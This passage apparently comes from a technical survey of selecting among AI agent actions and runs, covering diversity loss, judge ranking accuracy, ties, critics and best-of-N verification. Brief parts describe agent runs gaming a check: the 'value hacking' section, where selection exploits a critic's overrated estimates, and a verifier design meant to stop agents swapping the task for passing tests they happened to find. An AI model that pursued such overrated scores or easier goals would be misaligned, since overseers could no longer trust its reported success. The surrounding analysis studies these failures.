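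Resampling evens out the weights, but the copies share ancestors. Even with 64 equally weighted particles, over a third leave no copy at each step, and two particles have a 47% chance of sharing an ancestor within 40 steps. Unequal scores make lineages die out faster. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that standard particle filtering often loses diversity after resampling and commits too early, particularly when a process reward model guides it. The paper adds a step to maintain diversity among the particles.

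*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) finds a greater risk when the weights come from the generator's own uncertainty, which is a noisier signal than a trained reward model. A single high-confidence passage can make the filter commit to an incomplete solution. The paper's resampling procedure therefore detects and prevents "absorbing configurations," in which the set of particles freezes and its diversity collapses.

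### Diversity in mathematical reasoning

Fadeeva and colleagues measured diversity directly on 100 questions from MATH and 100 from OlympiadBench. For each question, they compared the wording of every pair of solutions using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Their diversity score is 1 minus the average overlap.

| Method | Diversity, MATH | Diversity, OlympiadBench | Pass@N, MATH | Pass@N, OlympiadBench |
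|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent solutions | 0.49 | 0.55 | 80% | 46% |
| Beam search by step correctness | 0.15 | 0.18 | 78% | 43% |
| Beam search by predicted success | 0.14 | 0.17 | 82% | 46% |
| Random acceptance guided by both scores | 0.28 | 0.44 | 85% | 52% |

Beam search reduced diversity by about 70%, which is more than would be expected if surviving solutions shared ancestors only by chance. These searches kept five solutions and extended each in five ways, so if the scores were uninformative, two survivors would share a parent with probability 1/6 at each step. Unaided solutions to OlympiadBench questions averaged only 4.6 steps, so about half of the surviving pairs would have no steps in common. If those pairs were as varied as independent solutions, overall diversity would be at least 0.27, but it was 0.17 or 0.18. Solutions with the same parent may have received similar scores,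 or the selector may have given higher scores to a particular style of solution.

Pass@N hardly changed, however. Beam search and independent sampling differed by at most three questions per benchmark. Much of the lost variety may have been in wording, or better individual solutions may have made up for the loss. A beam of five solutions to short problems is also a mild test. In Yu, Li and Wang's wider searches, pass@N did fall below that of independent sampling.

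The method with intermediate diversity had the highest pass@N on both benchmarks. Its solutions share no ancestors because it builds each one separately. It solved five or six more questions per benchmark than independent sampling, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Fadeeva and colleagues also tested twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a particle method that weights unfinished solutions by their predicted chance of success. With 25 particles, it averaged 57.5% over five benchmarks. A score-weighted vote over 25 independent solutions averaged 59.4% with almost the same number of generated tokens, and did better on every benchmark. Resampling therefore brought no benefit at this budget, possibly because it reduced diversity, but the study did not measure diversity for the particle method.

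### Repeated agent runs

When an agent selects at every turn, concentration appears across repeated attempts at the same task. If the selector picks the same wrong approach each time, the attempts will fail in the same way. Within one attempt, the agent keeps only a single run, so it has no beam in which lineages could merge.

Suppose success depends on one decision, and the generator proposes the right approach 30% of the time. If the selector ranks that approach higher, best-of-8 chooses it 94% of the time. If the selector ranks the wrong approach higher, the agent takes the right one only when all eight candidates propose it, which happens 0.007% of the time. If the selector ranks the right approach higher on half of such tasks, selection raises pass@1 from 30% to 47% but lowers pass@3 from 66% to 50%. The selector must be right on more than about 32% of the tasks to improve pass@1, and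 on more than 66% to improve pass@3. A developer who measures only pass@1 could therefore miss the loss of variety.

In experiments with agents, pass@3 has mostly risen with selection. Kang and colleagues ran each task three times, using pairwise comparisons to choose among eight actions at each turn. The selector was either the generator itself or a distilled copy trained to imitate a stronger model's comparisons. The table lists how many tasks each agent solved at least once.

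| Benchmark (tasks) | Generator size | No selection | Generator as selector | Distilled selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench-Lite (98) | 4 billion | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| TerminalBench-Lite (98) | 9 billion | 68 | 70 | 74 |
| TerminalBench-Lite (98) | 27 billion | 81 | 83 | 85 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) | 9 billion | 23 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified subset (50) | 9 billion | 27 | 29 | 31 |
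| FeatureBench-Mini (23) | 9 billion | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| FeatureBench-Mini (23) | 27 billion | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The exception is the 9-billion-parameter generator on FeatureBench-Mini, a set of tasks that add features to existing software. The distilled selector had a higher pass@1 than the undistilled one (7.3% versus 5.8%) but a lower pass@3 (13.0% versus 17.4%). The undistilled selector produced four successful runs on four different tasks, and the distilled one produced five on three tasks. Concentration would produce this pattern, but the number of tasks solved differs by only one. The 27-billion-parameter generator showed the opposite pattern on the same benchmark. Using the generator as its own selector left the number of successful runs at 12 but spread them over eight tasks instead of six.

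Weaker forms of selection gave less favourable results. On TerminalBench-Lite, the 9-billion-parameter agent solved 68 tasks at least once without selection. It solved 65 when it picked from a list of four actions at each turn, 66 with a list of eight, and 67 with pairwise comparison of four. Pairwise comparison still raised pass@1 by more than four points. The drops of one to three tasks could be due to chance, but they fit the calculation above, in which pass@3 requires a more accurate selector than pass@1 does.

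Bhandari and colleagues found that selection raised both pass@k over up to four runs and the share of tasks solved in all four runs, for both generators. The agents became more reliable without losing the ability to solve tasks they had solved only occasionally. However, the selectors were considerably stronger than the generators and probably made fewer systematic mistakes. Kang and colleagues' tests with the generator as its own selector are better evidence for developers who have no stronger model.

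Zainullina and colleagues compared ordinary runs with runs in which a critic chose among four actions at every turn. This guidance raised the chance of solving most problems, including some that the ordinary agent had failed in all 15 of its runs. As the number of complete runs grew, the gap between the guided and ordinary agents narrowed in both pass@N and the success rate of the run the critic picked. Zainullina and colleagues suggest that the two methods might eventually converge on the same solutions.

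Their figures for the picked runs only partly support this. When the system restarted runs that had ended without a submission, the guided agent's lead fell from 9.6 points with one run to 7.7 with five and 6.5 with ten. Without restarts, its lead was 10.6, 9.3 and 10.4 points, with no clear trend. Both comparisons used only 50 problems.

With enough runs, the guided and unguided agents' pass@N must converge. If the generator proposes an action with probability π, all N candidates will be that action with probability at least π^N, so selection never makes a run impossible. Both agents can therefore eventually solve the same tasks, although a run whose actions the selector ranks low may take too many attempts to be practical. The success rates of the runs the critic picks need not converge, because they also depend on how well it ranks each agent's runs. Guidance may make that ranking harder.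 Zainullina and colleagues found that choosing actions by the critic's values also raised those values, on average, for runs that failed.

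## How well do selectors rank candidates, and do they get worse later in a run?

Selection depends on how well a selector ranks candidates for the same task, and a selector can predict success well across a benchmark but be useless for this. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs on an easy task and 10% of its runs on a hard one, and a selector scores every easy run 0.9 and every hard run 0.1. The scores have a correlation of 0.8 with success, but all runs of the same task tie, so the system can only pick among them at random.

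### Overall agreement and ranking within a task

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores with the dataset's reference ratings on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. The correlation between its scores and the reference ratings was 0.47 overall, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, after subtracting each prompt's average. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick, and captured 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over random selection.

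Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the ratings. These shares imply that ranking within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the captured gain to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the other answers apart. Recalibrating the scores of several judges raised their overall correlation by about 23% on average but hardly changed the captured gain, because recalibration preserves the order of the candidates.

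The judges differed greatly on 500 of the prompts. Llama-3.3-70B had a within-prompt correlation of 0.23 and captured 19% of the possible gain, while GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 and captured 69%. Landesberg estimates that capturing half the gain on this data requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42. In most of these tests, the answers came from different models or system prompts. A pilot used several answers from a single generator, which is closer to ordinary best-of-N. Its overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured only 2.2% of the gain, a very uncertain figure because the pilot had just 24 prompts.

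Selectors of coding runs have a similar problem. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared several of them on eight runs per task from SWE-bench Verified. Of the selectors that read completed runs, the researchers' own baseline did best, capturing 27% of the possible gain with one generator and 35% with another. The best previously published selectors captured about 24% and 22%.

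Tests of judges for web agents often pool runs from many tasks. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) evaluates 12 judges against expert labels for over 1,300 web runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests newer judges on 292 of these runs, of which 32% succeeded. Language models that write out their judgements were correct on 77% to 89% of the runs they accepted, but they accepted only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. The odds of success were therefore about 7 to 17 times higher for runs these judges accepted than for all 292 runs. Some of this increase may come from recognizing easy tasks, which would not help a system choose between runs of the same task.

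### Ties and narrow margins

Coarse scores caused many of the errors in Landesberg's test. GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. In the other pairs, the higher-scoring answer was better 68% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin flip reduces this to 55%.

Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%. When separate scoring had tied two answers with different reference ratings, direct comparison picked the higher-rated answer 78.5% of the time. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates the captured gain for both methods. In a stricter test, where GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 each compared every pair among four answers, pairwise comparison did worse than separate scoring.

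Finer scores remove exact ties but can leave very small margins. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied Kwok and colleagues' selector to 180 Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs, five for each of 36 tasks. Every task had both successful and failed runs. Of the 180 scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between a task's two highest scores was 0.049, and the gap was below 0.02 on 14 tasks.

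This selector compares runs with each other, so scores near 0.5 are expected and do not alone show that it ranks badly. It picked a successful run on 24 of the 36 tasks. But small random variation can decide which run it picks. If each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, a run whose true score was 0.02 higher than another's would rank above it 76% of the time, rising to 96% for a difference of 0.049.

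Fewer ties do not guarantee better choices, since adding random digits to the scores would break every tie without adding any information about the runs. On one generator's runs, Yao and colleagues found that a fixed list of behavioural criteria produced a tie for first place on only 1.4% of tasks but did no better than a random pick. Criteria written for each task produced ties on 57% of tasks and did clearly better.

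### Forecasts improve as a run proceeds

The ideal score for an unfinished run is the chance that the generator will go on to succeed. Early in a run, even a selector that knew this chance exactly would often seem wrong. If one unfinished run has a 60% chance of success and another has 40%, then in cases where exactly one succeeds, the first run is the successful one only 69% of the time. The best accuracy a selector can reach rises as the outcomes become more certain.

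Zainullina and colleagues plotted their critic's average estimates over the course of successful and failed runs. The two averages differed slightly at the start, so the estimates reflected something about a problem's difficulty from its description alone. The gap widened as the runs proceeded. But the curves average over different problems. The initial gap would not help choose between runs of the same problem, and some of the later gap may also reflect differences in difficulty.

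In coding runs, much of the useful evidence appears only after the agent starts to edit. Yao and colleagues examined one run by a 9-billion-parameter agent on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. The median run reached its first edit at step 22 and its first check of an edit at step 28. They also tried to predict success from the share of files in the reference solution that the agent had opened, though an agent can find the right file and still write the wrong fix. This measure did best at step 25, when it ranked a successful run above a failed one 61% of the time.

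Their own method, Contextual Early Reward, ranks unfinished runs of the same task. In its version for selection, the system

1. retrieves lessons from the judge's earlier mistakes on other tasks,
2. has a model write weighted criteria after seeing all the candidates, and
3. scores each candidate on those criteria, citing evidence from the run.

A related version scored runs after 40 turns to train a small agent. Across 21,938 pairs of runs where both runs attempted the same task but had different final test results, the better run had the higher score 60.9% of the time, counting ties as errors. The scoring criteria came from a model that had seen how earlier runs of the same tasks ended, an advantage a selector would not have on a new task. The 60.9% figure also does not show how many pairs were misranked because the judge erred and how many because events after turn 40 changed the outcome.

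Learning which early actions were good is difficult for the same reason. If a critic's training labels are the final results, a sound early action gets a label of 0 whenever a later mistake makes the run fail. Zainullina and colleagues got the best results from temporal-difference learning, which partly replaces the final result with the critic's own estimates at later turns. This makes the labels less noisy but can carry the critic's errors back to earlier turns. They also found that when the critic was trained to discount distant rewards, runs were shorter and less successful, and agents tended to skip steps whose benefits came later, such as reproducing the bug or running tests.

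### Choosing the next action

Kang and colleagues tested whether selectors rank actions less reliably later in a run. They compared their distilled selector with GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model it had learned to imitate, on saved runs from 21 tasks the selector hadn't been trained on. At each saved state, both models compared candidate actions in pairs. The same action won the most comparisons under both models in 68% of states at turns 1 to 4 and in 54% at turns 17 to 32.

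This decline is compatible with better forecasts, because forecasting and choosing an action depend on differences of very different sizes. Suppose the unaided generator succeeds on a task with probability p. Its chance of success starts at p, changes from turn to turn, and ends at 1 or 0. The expected squared changes over the whole run add up to

p(1 − p)

With p = 0.5, the typical (root-mean-square) change is therefore about 0.06 per turn over 70 turns and 0.16 over ten turns. These figures are upper limits on the typical effect of choosing one action over another, because some of the change comes from the environment's response.

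Suppose a critic estimates each chance of success with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.1. If all changes in the chance of success come from the actions and are normally distributed, the critic ranks the better of two candidate actions first 82% of the time in the ten-turn run and 67% of the time in the 70-turn run. At the end of either run, success and failure differ by 1, so an error of 0.1 hardly matters. A critic can therefore tell successful finished runs from failed ones almost perfectly and still rank actions poorly on long tasks.

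The calculation gives an average over turns, so it does not show at which turns ranking will be hardest, which depends on where the important decisions fall. In runs collected during training, Yao and colleagues found that the agent's choice of words became more predictable, with average uncertainty falling from 0.399 nats per token in turns 1 to 40 to 0.312 in turns 41 to 80. They also observed that agents often corrected small mistakes but rarely gave up a wrong theory about the bug's cause. Later candidates may therefore have more similar chances of success, which would make them harder to rank but a wrong choice less harmful. A late command that deletes a needed file or submits unfinished work is an exception.

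Yao and colleagues suggest that this growing similarity reduces the benefit of judging candidates together. They compared joint and separate judging on 100 tasks. With Qwen 3.6 27B as the generator, joint judging raised success by eight points at 20 steps but by only one or two points at 40 to 80 steps. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, the gains showed no overall decline. They were three, five, three and five points at 20, 40, 60 and 80 steps.

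Kang and colleagues' figures have several other possible explanations. They measure agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol rather than correctness, and that stronger model may itself be less reliable at later turns. Two models may also disagree because several actions are equally good. The researchers removed duplicate actions, so if agents propose the same obvious command more often at the start, early turns have fewer distinct candidates and the models agree more often by chance. Long runs also contribute more late states, so the later figures give more weight to tasks that take the agent longer.

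The sample is also limited. The two figures come from 182 and 442 states, but all of these come from the same 21 tasks, and only eight of the tasks contributed states after turn 32. A difference of 14 points would be unlikely to arise by chance if the states were independent, but states from the same task may not be.

Overlong input seems an unlikely cause. When the distilled selector ran on a different set of terminal tasks, half its inputs were shorter than 6,500 tokens and 90% were shorter than 10,400, far below its limit of 61,440. More likely, the selector has difficulty predicting what a command will do. Another model reviewed the distilled selector's disagreements with GPT-5.6 Sol and judged 1,810 of them to be clear mistakes. About two thirds of these mistakes concerned the effect of a command or whether it could run in the current environment. Late in a run, both may depend on packages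 the agent installed or files it changed many turns earlier.

Continuing the run many times from each candidate action would directly test a selector's rankings, but it would take a lot of compute. At a success rate near 50%, detecting the typical difference between two actions in a 70-turn run would take roughly 280 continuations of each, even if the actions caused all the changes in value. This helps explain why experimenters rely on agreement between models instead of measuring which actions were best.

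### Value hacking

A critic that predicts the outcomes of ordinary runs well may do worse when it is used to choose actions. When Zainullina and colleagues used their critic this way, its average estimates for failed runs rose. They call this value hacking, because selection favours actions the critic overrates as well as actions that are better.

The harm from selecting candidates that the critic overrates depends on whether the critic's errors last. If an error disappears once the agent sees the action's result, selection inflates the estimate at each turn, but the inflation does not build up. If the critic overrates something that stays in the history, such as a confident but wrong diagnosis, the inflated estimate can persist. Later choices may then add other features that the critic overrates, moving the agent towards histories unlike those in the critic's training data.

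Higher estimates for failed runs do not prove that selection has exploited the critic's errors. Suppose guidance raises the chance of success halfway through every run from 20% to 40%, and a perfectly accurate critic reports that chance. The runs that later fail will then have a halfway estimate of 40% instead of 20%, even though the critic made no error. A better test would be to take guided and unguided states with the same estimate, let the unaided generator continue from each, and compare how often it succeeds. A lower success rate from the guided states would show that selection had exploited the critic's errors.

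Other evidence suggests that the critic's accuracy limited selection. Success stopped improving at about eight candidates per turn, which Zainullina and colleagues attribute to the critic's limited ability to tell candidates apart. They recommend repeatedly retraining the critic on failed runs that it had guided and scored too highly. This retraining would also have to continue as the generator changes.

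### Longer runs

A selector can seem more or less accurate on long runs than on short ones only because the tasks differ. In *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working in several languages, success rates generally fell as runs got longer for all nine models tested. If only 10% of very long runs succeed, a judge that rejects all of them is right 90% of the time but cannot pick out the successful ones.

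Yao and colleagues' results illustrate the problem. The table lists how often the chosen run eventually succeeded when Nemotron 3 Ultra generated the candidates. Each row includes only the tasks on which no candidate had submitted its work by that cutoff. SWE-RM is a trained reward model, and the task-specific criteria are the ones that often produced ties. Both scored complete runs in every row, while Contextual Early Reward scored runs only up to the cutoff.

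| Cutoff | Tasks left | SWE-RM | Task-specific criteria | Contextual Early Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 453 | 59.4% | 61.1% | 62.9% |
| 40 steps | 313 | 52.4% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| 60 steps | 188 | 44.7% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| 80 steps | 110 | 40.9% | 43.6% | 45.5% |

All three columns fall by 17 to 19 points, and Contextual Early Reward stays about two points ahead of the task-specific criteria. The simplest explanation is that the remaining tasks are harder. All the selectors might also rank longer runs less well, but checking this would require the success rates of a random pick and a perfect selector on each group of tasks.

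A judge can also give higher scores as runs get longer without becoming correspondingly more accurate. Yao and colleagues had their judge score one run on each of 500 problems every ten steps, without comparing it with other runs. The average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, although these were the same runs with the same final results. Treated as probabilities of success, the scores had an average log loss of 0.76 at step 10 and 3.51 at step 100. Both are worse than the 0.69 from always guessing 50%.

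An equal rise in all scores doesn't change how a system ranks runs at the same step, but it does bias comparisons between runs of different lengths. Best-first search makes such comparisons when it decides which unfinished run to extend. The bias could also affect best-of-N over complete runs, where one agent may finish in 30 turns and another in 90.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested selectors on 1,171 pairs of tool-using runs of 2 to 64 turns. The selector had to pick the better run in each pair. Many of the worse runs had only subtle faults, and some were good runs that the researchers had altered slightly. The table lists average accuracy by number of turns for prompted language models, which saw both runs together, and for reward models that scored each run separately.

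| Turns | Language-model judges | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The language-model judges were more accurate on the longest runs than on the shortest, while the reward models' accuracy fell almost to chance. However, the shortest runs mostly tested whether an agent knew when not to use a tool, and the longer ones involved planning or recovering from errors, so the table does not isolate the effect of length.

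When input length is measured in tokens, the results favour the reward models. Their accuracy declined gradually as inputs grew longer, while the language-model judges' accuracy dropped most sharply, to below chance beyond 32,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that reading two full runs at once overloads the judges. Few pairs can be that long, though, because the longest single run had fewer than 30,000 tokens and an average pair in the longest category had about 13,000. The drop is a reason to test a judge on long inputs before relying on it, but it doesn't show precisely at what length the judge's accuracy fails.

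Some of the judges' mistakes are specific to long interactions. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often favoured the run that completed the original plan. Judges also sometimes overlooked a safety violation at the end of a run because the agent had behaved well for many turns. The benchmark's correct answers came from other language models, but two human annotators agreed well with each other on a sample of 291 pairs.

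In Kang and colleagues' experiments, selection at every turn still helped on tasks that took many turns. On roughly the third of tasks where the unaided agent issued the most commands, the distilled selector raised success by 5 to 14 points, depending on the generator. These gains are probably somewhat inflated because the same unaided runs determined both the task groups and the baseline, so the long group includes tasks where the agent wandered and failed through bad luck. With the 9-billion-parameter generator, the gain was largest on tasks of medium length.

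## How much does picking the best of several complete runs help?

Experiments on best-of-N over complete runs use different generators, so their gains are easier to compare as a share of the largest possible gain:

(selected rate − single-run rate) / (pass@N − single-run rate)

The share is negative if the selector does worse than a random pick.

The table's first two rows come from Kwok and colleagues, the TMAX rows from Kang and colleagues, and the rows with a trained critic from Zainullina and colleagues.

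| Benchmark | Generator | Selector | N | Single run | Selected run | Pass@N | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Three models, one run each | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| TerminalBench-Lite | TMAX-4B | TMAX-4B | 3 | 38.8% | 34.7% | 57.1% | −22% |
| TerminalBench-Lite | TMAX-9B | TMAX-9B | 3 | 50.0% | 55.1% | 69.4% | 26% |
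| TerminalBench-Lite | TMAX-27B | TMAX-27B | 3 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 82.7% | 21% |
| 50 SWE-bench Verified problems | Fine-tuned Qwen 72B | Trained critic | 5 | 22.8% | 32.3% | — | — |
| 50 SWE-bench Verified problems | Fine-tuned Qwen 72B | Trained critic | 10 | 22.8% | 37.6% | — | — |
| 50 SWE-bench Verified problems | GPT-4o | Trained critic | 5 | 22.0% | 34.0% | — | — |

Apart from the 4-billion-parameter model, the selectors with a known pass@N captured 21% to 38% of the possible gain. Yao and colleagues' selectors, which chose among eight runs per task, captured a similar share. These percentages can depend on very few tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the nine-point gap between a single run and pass@5 is eight of the 89 tasks, and selection gained three of them. One more task would have raised the share from 38% to 50%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 25%.

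The absolute gain varies much more, because it depends on how often the generator fails tasks it can sometimes solve. In another test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kwok and colleagues collected 20 runs per task from an agent that succeeded 52.6% of the time. Selection raised the success rate to 67.4%, a gain of 14.8 points, compared with 3.4 points for GPT-5.5.

Selectors that run code may close more of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect selector. In *CodeMonkeys*, an agent runs further tests on the leading patches before choosing one. The system closed about half of the gap, resolving 57.7% of SWE-bench Verified when 69.8% of the problems had at least one correct candidate. However, its patches came from an older and weaker model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of running tests.

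### Scoring runs by expected value

In Kwok and colleagues' method, LLM-as-a-Verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads two runs of the same task and grades each on a 20-step scale, and the system averages the possible grades as described earlier. The full score of a run τ on task x is

R(x, τ) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ)·φ(v_g)

where p is the probability of grade v_g and φ(v_g) is that grade's numerical value. The sums cover C criteria, K repetitions and G grades. The main experiments used three criteria: whether the run met every requirement, whether its final output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. With eight repetitions of each, a comparison of two runs takes 24 readings.

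The system rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and converts their difference into a preference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

A run that scores 0.9 against another's 0.6 gets 0.57 of a win, and the other gets 0.43. Since two scores can differ by at most 1, a run always gets between 0.27 and 0.73 of a win from each comparison. The system picks the run with the highest average over its comparisons. These averages lie close to 0.5, which partly explains the clustered scores discussed earlier.

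The tournament described earlier reduces the number of comparisons by matching every run against only a few leaders, called pivots. In the test with 20 runs per task, comparing every pair took 13,111 comparisons across the benchmark and achieved 67.4%. Three pivots achieved 66.2% with 4,723 comparisons, and nine achieved 67.1% with 9,630. An earlier tournament method, V1, achieved 64.6% with 1,400. V1 therefore achieved about 80% of the improvement over a single run that comparing every pair did, with roughly a tenth of the comparisons.

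Kwok and colleagues measured what each part of the score adds by testing how often the selector ranked a successful run above a failed one. Moving from the coarsest to the finest scale raised this accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Using sixteen repetitions instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%, but each added repetition helped less because some errors recur in every one. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%. Even at 78% accuracy, it is difficult to pick the best run from a larger pool. If only one of five runs succeeded and the selector's errors were independent, it would rank that run above all four failures 37% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick.

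Finer scores helped a judge choose between two runs of the database query described earlier, where one run checked its result properly and the other did not. Over 100 evaluations, whole-number scores ranked the correct run higher 12 times and tied the two runs 88 times. If coin flips had settled the ties, the judge would have been right about 56 times. Expected values on the 20-step scale ranked the correct run higher 77 times, but they ranked the wrong run higher the other 23 times, which whole-number scores never did.

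Having a stronger model analyze the runs first also improved the rankings. GPT-5.5's interface does not provide the probabilities that the method needs, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash score the runs after reading it. With one repetition, this combination ranked pairs correctly 80.1% of the time, compared with about 75% for either model alone.

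In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, the three runs per problem came from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, which averaged 76.1%. Opus alone is a better baseline, because a developer could have used it every time and solved 76.8%. Selection gained only 1.4 points over Opus, or seven of 500 problems, and required two more runs per problem.

One test with a different agent program has a similar problem. Selection among GPT-5.3-Codex runs reached 71.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Kwok and colleagues compare this with 62.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 68.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those differences reflect both the effect of selection and the use of different models. In another test, selection among Opus 4.6 runs reached 79.4%, compared with 74.7% for that model's single runs on the public leaderboard. This 4.7-point difference is a better estimate of the benefit of selection, although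 the leaderboard runs may differ from those in the pool.

### Checking the result instead of reading about it

A transcript may omit facts that decide whether a run succeeded, such as the contents of a file the agent never opened again. Agent-as-a-Verifier, the method of Sun and colleagues, therefore inspects the final files and runs programs on them. It works as follows:

1. A model divides the run into specific claims, ending with the claim that the delivered result is correct. It does this before any checks run, so their results can't influence the list.
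2. Another model works out what the task requires. For the final claim, it sees only the task and information about the environment before the run. The agent therefore can't replace the task with an easier goal, such as passing the tests it happened to find.
3. A critic looks for missing requirements and for ones so strict that they would reject correct work.
4. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, a second runs it, and a third reviews the evidence.
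5. An ordinary program combines the results into a certificate, which records the claims, checks and evidence and gives the run a verdict.

The verdicts, from best to worst, are verified, supported, partial, unverified and refuted. "Supported" means all requirements held but some of the evidence was limited. A check that crashes or can't run contributes no positive evidence. To pass, a final claim needs at least some evidence from the delivered environment, not just the agent's logs. The system picks the run with the best verdict and uses the detailed results to break ties.

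Sun and colleagues tested the method on 445 recorded runs, five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They replayed each run's commands in a fresh container to reconstruct its final state. All five runs passed on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so selection could change the result only on the other 36. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for both, Agent-as-a-Verifier got credit for 30 of these tasks and LLM-as-a-Verifier for 24.

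The 30 is optimistic because the scoring rule credits a task if any top-ranked run passes, even if others tied with it fail. A selector that gave every run the same verdict would get credit for all 36 tasks. A deployed system has to submit one run, so it would sometimes submit a failed run from a tie. If a passing run had tied with one failing run on 12 of the 30 credited tasks, choosing between them at random would have lowered the expected total to 24, the same as the other method. LLM-as-a-Verifier probably benefits less from this rule because its averages rarely tie.

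It is also unclear how much either method improved on a random pick. Each of the 36 pools contains between one and four successful runs, so a random pick would succeed on between 7 and 29 tasks on average. If the pools averaged three successful runs, a random pick would succeed on about 22. LLM-as-a-Verifier would then have achieved 17% of the possible gain over a random pick, and Agent-as-a-Verifier up to 58%.

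Some of the six-task difference may come from the version of LLM-as-a-Verifier that Sun and colleagues used. GPT-5.6 Luna did not provide probabilities, so the selector used the scores the model wrote out instead of the expected values that are central to the method. With probabilities from DeepSeek V4 Flash, LLM-as-a-Verifier solved about 28 of the 36 tasks on the same runs. This reduces the difference to about two tasks, although the selectors then use different models.

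Agent-as-a-Verifier's six misses had three causes. In two misses, the system verified a failed run because its checks relied on something the agent itself had produced. For example, it checked a recovered database against the agent's own repaired copy. In two others, it rejected the only successful run because it read a requirement too literally. It refuted one video-processing program for importing a standard Python module because the task mentioned only three other libraries. In the last two, it could not run the decisive check, which in one case required an image-segmentation model unavailable in the sandbox. Sun and colleagues repeated some evaluations with a stronger model, which corrected several errors but made the same mistakes about the database and the video program.

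These checks are also slow. Generating a run took about three minutes and cost two cents, whereas checking it took tens of minutes. At 30 minutes per run, checking five runs one after another would take as long as generating 50 more. LLM-as-a-Verifier needed only about five comparisons per task, at a few seconds each. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of compute, as Sun and colleagues recommend for future work.

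### Self-judging and trained critics

Many developers have no selector stronger than their generator. Kang and colleagues tested this case by using each TMAX model to judge its own runs in a pivot tournament. Best-of-3 raised the number of the 98 tasks solved from 49 to 54 for the 9-billion-parameter model and from about 70 to 72 for the 27-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 38 to 34 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

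None of these changes is conclusive. If one of the three runs for each task were chosen at random, the number of tasks solved would vary by about two to three from one draw to the next. The smallest model may therefore have selected about as well as chance rather than favoring failed runs. Either way, it provided no evidence of a benefit, although pass@3 left room for 18 more tasks. The 9-billion-parameter selector used two repetitions and no reasoning before scoring, a lighter setup than Kwok and colleagues used. Larger pools still improved its results, with 56 tasks solved at best-of-5 and 58 at best-of-7.

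In earlier work from 2025, Zainullina and colleagues trained a critic to choose among complete runs. It raised success from 22.8% to 32.3% with five runs and 37.6% with ten. The 22.8% already reflects a simple form of selection, because the system reran an agent up to ten more times if it stopped without submitting its work, for instance because it ran out of context. Without this rule, success was 16.2%.

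The critic also worked with a generator that was not used in its training. Although it was based on Llama 3.1 70B, a relatively modest model, it raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22% to 34% with five runs, or six more problems out of 50. A different sample of 50 problems could easily give a rate several points higher or lower, so these experiments are better evidence that the critic helps than of how much it helps.

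### What the selector should read

A long run may contain hundreds of pages of commands and output, most of it irrelevant to whether the run succeeded. Cutting the text to a fixed length can remove the relevant part. In one configuration of LLM-as-a-Verifier, Sun and colleagues kept only the last 64,000 characters of each run because the version without a limit did not complete. A selector with that limit can't detect an early mistake unless its effects appear in the text that was kept.

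In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (2026), a model instead turns each run into a structured summary of its main hypotheses, progress and failures. A procedure called Recursive Tournament Voting then pairs the summaries, has a model vote eight times on each pair, and repeats this with the winners until one remains. Comparing summaries worked substantially better than comparing complete runs, especially in the later rounds.

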